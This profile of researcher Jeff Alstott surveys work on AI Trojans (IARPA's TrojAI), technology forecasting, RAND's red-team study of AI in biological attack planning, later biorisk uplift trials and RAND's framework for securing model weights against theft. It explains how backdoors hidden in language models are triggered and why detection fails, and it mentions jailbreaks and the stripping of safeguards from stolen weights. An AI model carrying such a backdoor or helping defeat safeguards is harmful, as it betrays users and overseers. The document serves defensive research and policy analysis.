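# Jeff Alstott on assessing the national-security risks of frontier AI

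## Alstott's career and his research on forecasting technology

Jeff Alstott is an information scientist who works on forecasting technology and on the national-security risks of new technology. He has managed research for the US intelligence agencies and held two posts at the White House. He also founded the Technology and Security Policy center (TASP) at RAND, which describes itself as a research organisation that develops solutions to public policy problems (RAND, 2026). In 2023 he proposed to the US Senate a system for assessing whether the most capable AI models threaten national security.

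Frontier models are AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing when they are developed. Developers make such a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until it performs well. The weights encode what the trained model can do, so anyone who copies them has the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, for example 10^26. To find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, evaluators may use a red team, a group of people who play the adversary to test a risk or a defence.

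Alstott took his doctorate at Cambridge on complex networks, systems that can be described as points joined by links. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*, an undated biography from his White House years, lists work for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the World Bank and the University of Chicago, and publications ranging from animal behaviour and computational neuroscience to technology forecasting. He then joined IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research on hard problems for the US intelligence agencies. According to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, he also helped lead working groups on how those agencies collect and analyse intelligence about AI. At the White House, he was Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security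 Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy. He also worked for the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, as Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks. He then went to RAND and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

### Programmes at IARPA

IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a staff page archived in December 2020, lists three programmes under Alstott's name: FOCUS, DIVA and TrojAI. An IARPA manager designs a programme, sets its goals and tests, and controls its budget, while outside teams do the research. FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings) tried to measure which methods were accurate for judging what would have happened had events gone differently. DIVA (Deep Intermodal Video Analytics) tested software that picks out activities in footage from many cameras.

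TrojAI bears most directly on AI risk. The call for proposals, U.S. Army Contracting Command's *TrojAI* (2019), names Alstott as programme manager. A Trojan is a backdoor that an attacker hides in an AI model. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker wants. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A Trojan could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

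The programme measured how well software could distinguish models with Trojans from clean ones. Evaluators prepared models of both kinds, withheld some from the research teams, and tested the teams' detectors on those. The National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. The detectors had to work on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the training data.

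*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes how far this work got. Research began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to the removal of Trojans. Kristopher Reese was the manager by then or soon afterwards, so Alstott was responsible only for the programme's beginnings, and the findings are the work of Reese and the research teams.

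Two ways of finding Trojans emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a Trojan became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that activates the Trojan. It needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

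The teams also found backdoors that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate Trojan. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The teams could weaken a Trojan but could not be certain they had removed it. The older detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Frontier models are therefore hard to assess for Trojans, since ordinary testing leaves a Trojan dormant and inspecting the weights cannot rule one out.

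### Improvement rates from patents

Alstott's own forecasting research concerned the more general question of how fast a technology improves. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020), Triulzi, Alstott and Magee tried to estimate that rate for 30 technologies from patents alone.

An improvement rate is the yearly proportional gain in some measure of performance, such as the energy stored per kilogram of battery or the number of genetic letters sequenced per dollar. Small differences in the rate compound into large differences in performance. A technology that improves by 10% a year is about 2.6 times as good after ten years (1.1^10), while one that improves by 40% a year is about 29 times as good (1.4^10).

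*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, the companion data paper by Triulzi and Magee (2020), describes how to calculate the observed rates. Each rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance against the year. The fit uses only record-breaking data points and, where the series is long enough, only those after 1976, when the patent data begin. The line explains between 73% and 99% of the variation, depending on the technology. The slope is a continuous rate, so with a slope of k, performance multiplies by e^(10k) over ten years. A listed rate of 0.40 therefore means a factor of about 55, and the 29-fold gain in the example above corresponds to a slope of about 0.34.

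Long series of performance data are rare, but almost every technology has patents. Each patent cites earlier ones, so the 5.26 million US utility patents granted between 1976 and 2015 form a network. The researchers measured a patent's position in this network with a score called the search path node pair count. The score is roughly the number of pairs, each with one earlier and one later patent, that are linked by citation chains passing through that patent. For example, a patent that builds on three earlier patents and leads to four later ones, directly or through intermediaries, connects twelve pairs. A high score means that much of the later work builds on the invention, directly or indirectly.

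Raw scores are misleading, however, because older patents have had more time to gather descendants and patenting habits change over the decades. The researchers therefore randomised the whole citation network 1,000 times and calculated how many standard deviations a patent's real score lay above or below its scores in the random networks. They then ranked this result against those of other patents filed in the same year, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

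For each technology, they averaged this corrected score over the patents that the technology's own patents cite. Using the cited patents is practical because their scores are available when a new patent is filed, while the new patent's own centrality takes years to show. Of the 30 technologies, electronic computation scored highest, at 0.78, and milling machines lowest, at 0.27.

The researchers chose among many possible predictors by fitting a regression to a random half of the 30 technologies and using it to predict the improvement rates of the other half. They repeated this over many random draws, and with the patents available up to each year until 2015. The centrality of the cited patents was the most reliable predictor. Triulzi and colleagues report that it accounts for 64% of the variance in improvement rates, equivalent to a correlation of 0.8.

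The size of the remaining errors is easier to see for individual technologies. Triulzi and Magee list the rates below, and the formula above converts them into ten-year factors.

| Technology | Observed rate | Rate estimated from patents | Ten-year factor, observed | Ten-year factor, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 | 670 | 43 |
| Semiconductor memory | 0.432 | 0.454 | 75 | 94 |
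| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 27 | 27,000 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 19 | 3.5 |
| Batteries | 0.070 | 0.121 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

For 21 of the 30 technologies, the estimate is within a factor of two of the observed rate. That is respectable for a method that uses only citations, and good enough to sort fast-moving fields from slow ones. It is much less useful for predicting how capable a technology will be by a given date, because an error in the rate compounds over time. The estimate is least accurate for electronic computation because that technology has the highest centrality score. The published estimates rise roughly exponentially with the score, and each additional 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by nearly 1.9, so the highest score produces an extreme estimate.

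The 64% figure may also be somewhat too high, because the sample of thirty technologies is small and the researchers used it both to choose the predictor and to judge it. Some of the observed rates are unreliable. The series for genome sequencing has seven data points and ends in 2004, and the one for 3D printing has five. Each technology also has only one measure of performance and one slope, so the analysis can't capture a sudden change of pace.

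None of the 30 technologies is a software or machine-learning technology; the closest are computation and chips. Patents are also a poor measure of AI progress, because developers put much of it into code, data and papers, or keep it secret. The study is evidence that rates of technical progress are partly predictable, but it does not provide a forecast for frontier AI.

Anuraag Singh, Triulzi and Magee later applied the method far more widely, without Alstott, in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They sorted the US patent system into 1,757 technology domains. According to MIT News, they identified these domains from the overlap between the US and international patent classification systems. Most of the domains they added, however, have no record of performance over time to check the estimates against.

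### APTO

Citation patterns may indicate how fast a field tends to move, but not what would speed it up, which a government would like to know when deciding where to spend money. NSF took up this harder problem in June 2023 with a programme called Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO), with Alstott as the named contact. His SCAI biography lists him as running an NSF programme on technology forecasting and the returns on research investment.

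The call for proposals, NSF's *Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes (APTO)* (2023), distinguishes three outcomes. Capability is the best technical performance anyone has achieved with an artefact or method. Production is the quantity made at a given level of capability, and use is how many instances are in service or how heavily people use them. One example model in the call would give the probability that the best telecommunications hardware of 2030 will have a bandwidth within a certain range. Another would predict how many quantum computers of a given size the United States will produce in 2035, and a third would predict how much synthetic DNA or RNA a given country will consume in 2040.

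NSF points out that decades can pass between the first demonstration of a capability and its production at any notable scale, whereas a new machine-learning capability can reach a billion personal devices overnight. A government that notices a dangerous capability has time to react before many people have it with most technologies, but may have very little time with software.

APTO calls for causal models that predict how, and by how much, an outcome would change if investment changed. Its tests are also stricter than the patent study's. A model trained on data up to a given year must give probabilities for outcomes at least five years later, and ideally decades later. Its builders should score those probabilities against what happened, using standard measures such as log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. They should also compare the model with simple extrapolation of past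 trends, which elaborate forecasting models do not always beat. Because nearly all of this testing uses historical data, the call warns that researchers may accidentally fit their models to known outcomes, and suggests holding back data on whole technologies as a check.

NSF announced APTO as a $30 million programme. The first awards went to Artemis Intelligence, Insilicom, Macrocosm, Northwestern University and the University of Chicago. NSF said these awards could be worth up to $51.4 million over five years. Under the terms of the call, each year's funding after the first depends on a review of progress. The awards are meant to establish whether this kind of causal forecasting works.

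### TASP and CAST

Alstott founded TASP at RAND to do what SCAI calls policy research and development on technology competition and risks. TASP and the Meselson Center were among the first centres in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, and have since merged into the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Before the merger, TASP covered AI policy, while the Meselson Center covered AI security and biosecurity, according to RAND's job advertisement *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*. In under three years the two had grown to about 75 full-time staff. Their publications dealt with securing model weights, verifying international agreements, producing energy for AI, and preventing the creation of mirror life, a potential form of life built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules.

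The merged centre's research remains broad. RAND lists work on the computing power that frontier AI needs, the use of that computing power as a policy tool, the protection of AI systems against attackers, AI's cybersecurity abilities, and the early detection and containment of outbreaks. CAST runs an initiative called Canary on risk evaluation and biosecurity with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It is also developing AI analysts to carry out its own research at machine speed. RAND's red-team experiment on biological attack planning and its analysis of how attackers could steal model weights belong to the same line of work. Most of CAST's publications are by people other than Alstott, its founder, so they are a poor guide to his views.

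RAND's *Staff* page, as it stood on 17 November 2026, lists Sella Nevo as CAST's founding director and does not include Alstott among the centre's leaders. The page covers only leadership, so his absence does not show that he has left RAND. In the last dated description of his position, from 26 April 2025, SCAI lists him as founding director of TASP, senior information scientist and professor of policy analysis at RAND, and an expert at NSF.

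## The experiment on AI and biological attack planning

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his written statement to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, Alstott (2023) said that existing AI models could help non-state actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics, from conception to implementation. He expected the barriers to fall as models improved, until one person acting alone could cause a pandemic that kills millions. He cited no study for either claim, and the opinions are his own and not RAND's, according to a footnote.

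Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, then asked Alstott about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He answered more cautiously, saying that there was a risk but researchers were still working out how large it was (U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He said RAND was running an experiment that compared how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, but it was unfinished and he could not comment on intermediate results.

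The two statements are compatible, because a model can help an attacker without making the attack more likely to succeed, for example by explaining something the attacker would have found with a search engine. The important measure for security is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the resources they would have anyway. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without the model, and RAND's experiment had one.

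### Whether information is the last barrier

Alstott told the senators that information was the last barrier to biological weapons, and that he expected AI to keep lowering it. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain fissile material, but a pandemic needs no such material because the cells of infected people produce more of the pathogen. Machines that synthesise genes were also becoming cheaper and more common. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, he added that non-state actors had never succeeded with a biological weapon on a strategic scale, but that the classified record, which outsiders cannot check, contained fairly recent close calls.

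Dewey Murdick, executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed at the same hearing. He said the information barrier was already extremely low, which would leave chatbots little room to lower it. Murdick (2023), in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, described a chatbot as a convenient tool for gathering information and thought recent press coverage might exaggerate the threat. He wrote that anyone determined to cause harm could already find scientific protocols online and learn basic laboratory techniques from YouTube. He wanted Congress to concentrate on physical materials, above all by requiring makers of custom DNA to screen orders. Alstott also recommended such screening, so the two differed mainly over how much AI models add to the danger.

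Past failures don't clearly support either of them. Gregory Allen, the third witness, reminded the senators that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had repeatedly tried and failed to use biological weapons in the 1990s, despite having scientifically trained members. A good enough AI model might have helped if the cult lacked information, but might have made little difference if the cult lacked practical skill.

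### The red-team study

RAND published the results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The experiment matches what Alstott had told the Senate, and some of its chat logs date from three days after the hearing. Alstott is not an author, but Mouton, Lucas and Guest thank him in the acknowledgments for overseeing the research portfolio that included the study.

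The researchers wrote four scenarios, each setting out a malicious group's aims, target and resources. The groups were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies and a private military company. Twelve teams of three people took part, with three teams on each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned one of the three to use only the internet, one to use the internet and a large language model identified only as LLM A, and one to use the internet and a different model, LLM B. Both models were available in summer 2023. Each team was meant to include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

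Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for an attack. Nobody did any laboratory work. Eight experts then judged the plans, four on biological feasibility and four on operational feasibility. They scored each plan from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored the plans again.

Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score by taking the square root of their product. A plan that scores 5 for one and 1 for the other gets about 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 for both gets 3. The formula penalises lopsided plans because an attack needs both its biology and its operations to work.

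| Condition | Teams | Viability | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.06 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 3.94 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | 3.13 | 2.81 |
| All teams with a model | 8 | 3.30 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower for viability than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Neither model had a statistically significant effect by itself. The most suggestive result was a gain of 0.88 points in operational feasibility with LLM A, with a p-value of 0.14.

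The chat logs and interviews suggest some reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. LLM B was more forthcoming, but some of its users had to spend time checking its answers. The models produced some troubling text, but Mouton and colleagues judged it no more harmful than what was already online.

### What twelve teams can show

A null result from so few teams is weak evidence that the models made no difference. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model that runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points. The models could therefore have made the plans noticeably worse or noticeably better. By Mouton and colleagues' own estimate, the experiment could detect a difference of about 1 point, and it would take ten times as many teams to detect one of 0.22. (Precision improves with the square root of the sample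 size, so the true figure is probably nearer twenty times.)

Differences between the teams were much larger than that. The researchers added three teams to one of the scenarios, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third was skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen teams. Only four experts rated its plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the plan was clearly among the better ones. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature and say that neither the model nor the jailbreaks contributed much. That fits Murdick's view that the information was already available.

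With only one team for each combination of scenario and condition, a strong or weak team can easily hide a model's effect or create the appearance of one. A more sensitive experiment would need many more teams with closely matched skills.

All the plans were poor, and none reached 7, the lowest score rated satisfactory. It is somewhat reassuring that trained researchers with the internet and a 2023 model could not produce a workable plan in the time they had. The result is also consistent with history. The Global Terrorism Database, which the study cites, lists 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used biological weapons, with a median death toll of zero.

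But because all the plans scored low, the experiment offers no evidence on whether a model could help a more capable group turn a nearly workable plan into a workable one. Real attackers might also have more time or expertise than the role-players did.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. The low scores and the chat logs support that conclusion better than the p-value does. The researchers also said that their results could not rule out a risk, and they did not test models without safeguards. Their study is consistent with Alstott's claim that existing models could assist an attacker, but it provides no evidence that this assistance amounted to uplift.

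### Newer models and tests of knowledge

The RAND result matched the general view for about a year. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, found that publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. It also stressed that information is only one part of a chain that ends with physically producing and releasing a weapon.

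By then, however, models were quickly getting better at tests of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes substantial advances since May 2024 in tests of expertise related to biological weapons. In these tests, a model answers questions, but nobody has to use the answers. A high score is therefore evidence of what the model knows, but little evidence of how much a user would gain from it.

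Planning trials with human participants also began to give different results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one in May 2025 on acquiring biological weapons. According to *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, people performed 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and the company activated stricter protections as a result. The tasks and scoring differed from RAND's, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a gain that large suggests that the 2023 finding went out of date within two years.

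Carrying out a plan may also require tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people gain through practice and can't easily put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If biological weapons depend on such skills, a chatbot's explanations will be of limited help to an attacker.

RAND itself published a challenge to this reassuring idea, again without Alstott as an author. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in 2011 after teaching himself difficult chemical syntheses. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that Breivik had no scientific training and relied on online sources, persistence and repeated troubleshooting.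 Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations needed to work with animal viruses.

They then break technical success down into elements that a language model can describe, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures. In dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), they judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They call for better tests, but Brent and McKelvey concede in the June 2025 preprint that it may already be too late for these to make much difference.

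The dialogues are good evidence that the models could explain much of what people had assumed was tacit knowledge. They do not measure uplift, which would require comparing people who followed the guidance with people who worked without it. Breivik's case also complicates the argument about AI, because he managed without a language model. His example shows how far a determined person could get with the internet alone, which was Murdick's point.

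### Tests of laboratory skill

Researchers can directly test whether AI helps people at the laboratory bench. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) describe an early effort at Los Alamos National Laboratory to assess how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, and they urge governments to move faster.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, the largest public one, of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind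 and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, were off. Participants received training in safety and in using language models, but not in the laboratory work. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to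 2.62.

Here too, the null result on the main measure rests on little data. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result still makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices working on tasks like these.

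The records also suggest that the models' errors may have held people back. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups in the experiment rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues caution against treating these results as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users might get more out of the same models. The models are also more than a year older than those of late 2026. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project.

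### Anthropic's assessments in 2026

For newer models, the main public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, came to the same conclusion with some uncertainty. The company's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 also treats that model as having reached CB-1. For known weapons, these conclusions are close to what Alstott said in 2023 about the models that existed then, but they concern far more capable systems.

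These classifications are a company's judgments about its own products, not measured success rates like those in the laboratory trial. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run. Such tests take time, and Anthropic released several new models in the summer of 2026 alone.

The judgments also depend on whether a model's safeguards are in place. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. Some of RAND's teams in 2023 got little help because their model refused to answer. An attacker who stole a model's weights could train away those refusals and run the model without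 the developer's filters.

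## The analysis of how AI model weights could be stolen

Alstott co-wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how such thefts could happen, with Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley. It came out in May 2024, after an interim report in 2023 by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Alstott and Jason Matheny. Nevo and colleagues concentrate on weights because a thief who has them avoids most of the cost of making a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about two-thirds of a cent per thousand words. (The report gives this as the price of a single word, evidently by mistake.)

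A thief who has the weights can also remove most of the model's safeguards, which Google DeepMind (2025) gave as a reason for recommending stronger security. Weights are also easier to protect than the other ingredients of a model. An engineer can remember a model's design, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights, by contrast, fill terabytes of storage, and most people who use a model never need to read the file. Even so, Nevo and colleagues cite leaks of models from Meta and Mistral.

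### Interviews and feasibility scores

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The rest were security professionals from industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. They also looked for documented attacks on computer systems of all kinds. The researchers listed an attack method, or vector, if they found a real case of it or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely. They also included some vectors because several experts reported cases that are not public.

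The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the security system altogether. The other five are AI-specific attacks, access to protected data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (recruiting or pressuring people). Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief may need only one route.

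The experts scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation by the most capable attacker in the class would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

The scores are therefore not measured frequencies, and they do not show how vulnerable a particular frontier developer is. They also do not account for repeated attempts. If an attack has a 10% chance of working, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of their standard operations a year.

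Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so Nevo and colleagues had to judge what the typical opinion was. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but agreed much less about states, whose operations often stay secret. As Nevo and colleagues argue, this secrecy is a reason to suspect that the scores underestimate states, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

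### Attackers and security levels

The framework has five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions. Each class covers operations up to roughly the size in the table.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
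|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

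Insiders have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but they start with access. Nevo and colleagues put both in the OC3 category because defending against either takes a similar investment.

To place a defence, they found the weakest class of attacker that scores above 1 for the vector. If a vector scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but 3 for OC4, defences against it first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors are likely infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have overlooked them. The experts helped to adjust the resulting lists, partly to add independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

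### A developer moving from SL2 to SL4

A developer that protects its newest model at SL2 would keep the weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypt them, and monitor copies across its network. It would log what staff do and require them to use hardware security keys for sensitive work. It would also hire outside reviewers and reward people who report flaws. These measures should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target, but they are not designed to stop an employee who already has access from copying the weights.

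At SL3, the developer has to plan for that employee. It moves the weights to a small number of dedicated machines, and researchers can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Automated systems flag unusual behaviour, and an elite outside red team with access to the designs and code tests whether an insider could succeed. These measures also hinder an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people at most, while others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

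At SL4, the developer expects attacks by states, which may know of many undisclosed software flaws, so it builds its most important protections into hardware. One of these limits how fast data can leave the storage system. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy them in about 27 minutes. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying would take 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

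The developer also adopts confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to secure the weights while the model runs. It bans personal devices near the machines, vets its investors and tests its defenses by having people try to steal the weights. These measures make research slower and less convenient, and one of the most capable states might still steal the weights if it made the operation a top priority.

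Nevo and colleagues found that experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable guide to good practice, but the upper two are closer to informed guesses.

### Priorities and the time needed for SL5

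Nevo and colleagues single out eight urgent measures, most feasible within about a year. They want developers to write a security plan focused on theft of the weights, keep all copies on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and harden the interfaces those people use. They also recommend insider-threat programmes, several layers of defence, capable outside red teams and confidential computing. They consider confidential computing the hardest of the eight.

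*Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable in 2024. Developing and installing the necessary protections might take around five years, and developers would probably need help from the national security community. The report therefore recommended starting work early on completely isolated networks and specialised hardware.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, is working to a similar timetable. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. A developer could then activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on the measures that take longest, such as constructing secure buildings and adding new features to AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether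 private companies can vet their staff well enough without government involvement.

### Adoption of the levels

Google and Anthropic both use the levels in their safety policies, but neither has unconditionally promised to reach SL4. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts RAND's security goals but not its lists of measures. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, and SL3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For a model that could give people serious help with biological weapons, it recommends only "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google reasons that the groups such a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft. That is plausible for direct theft, but those groups could also use a copy that a more capable thief leaked.

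Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce expertise in developing novel biological weapons, and for those that could automate AI research. The company says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. It now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

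Governments have been less explicit. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) describes the work on weights as a standard that many frontier developers now use. In it, Nevo says that RAND has advised the US government and developers on building highly secure data centres. RAND has also examined how the government could strengthen the industry's security, using case studies of compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors. None of this legally requires anyone to reach a given security level, although Alstott has personally recommended that the law require security.

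In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. All three articles rely on the same newspaper report, so they don't independently confirm it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, also places frontier developers at about SL3.

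Two incidents in 2026 make these ratings more believable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July, the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. Using a model or an employee's account is not the same as copying the weights, but SL3 is meant to make this kind of access less useful to a thief.

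### Algorithmic insights

A competitor can also gain from knowing how a developer built its model. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Nevo and Bradley worked on both reports, but Alstott is not an author of the second.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen insight can be used in successive models, but only by someone with the computing power, data and skilled staff to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who stole a year's worth of these improvements could therefore train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power.

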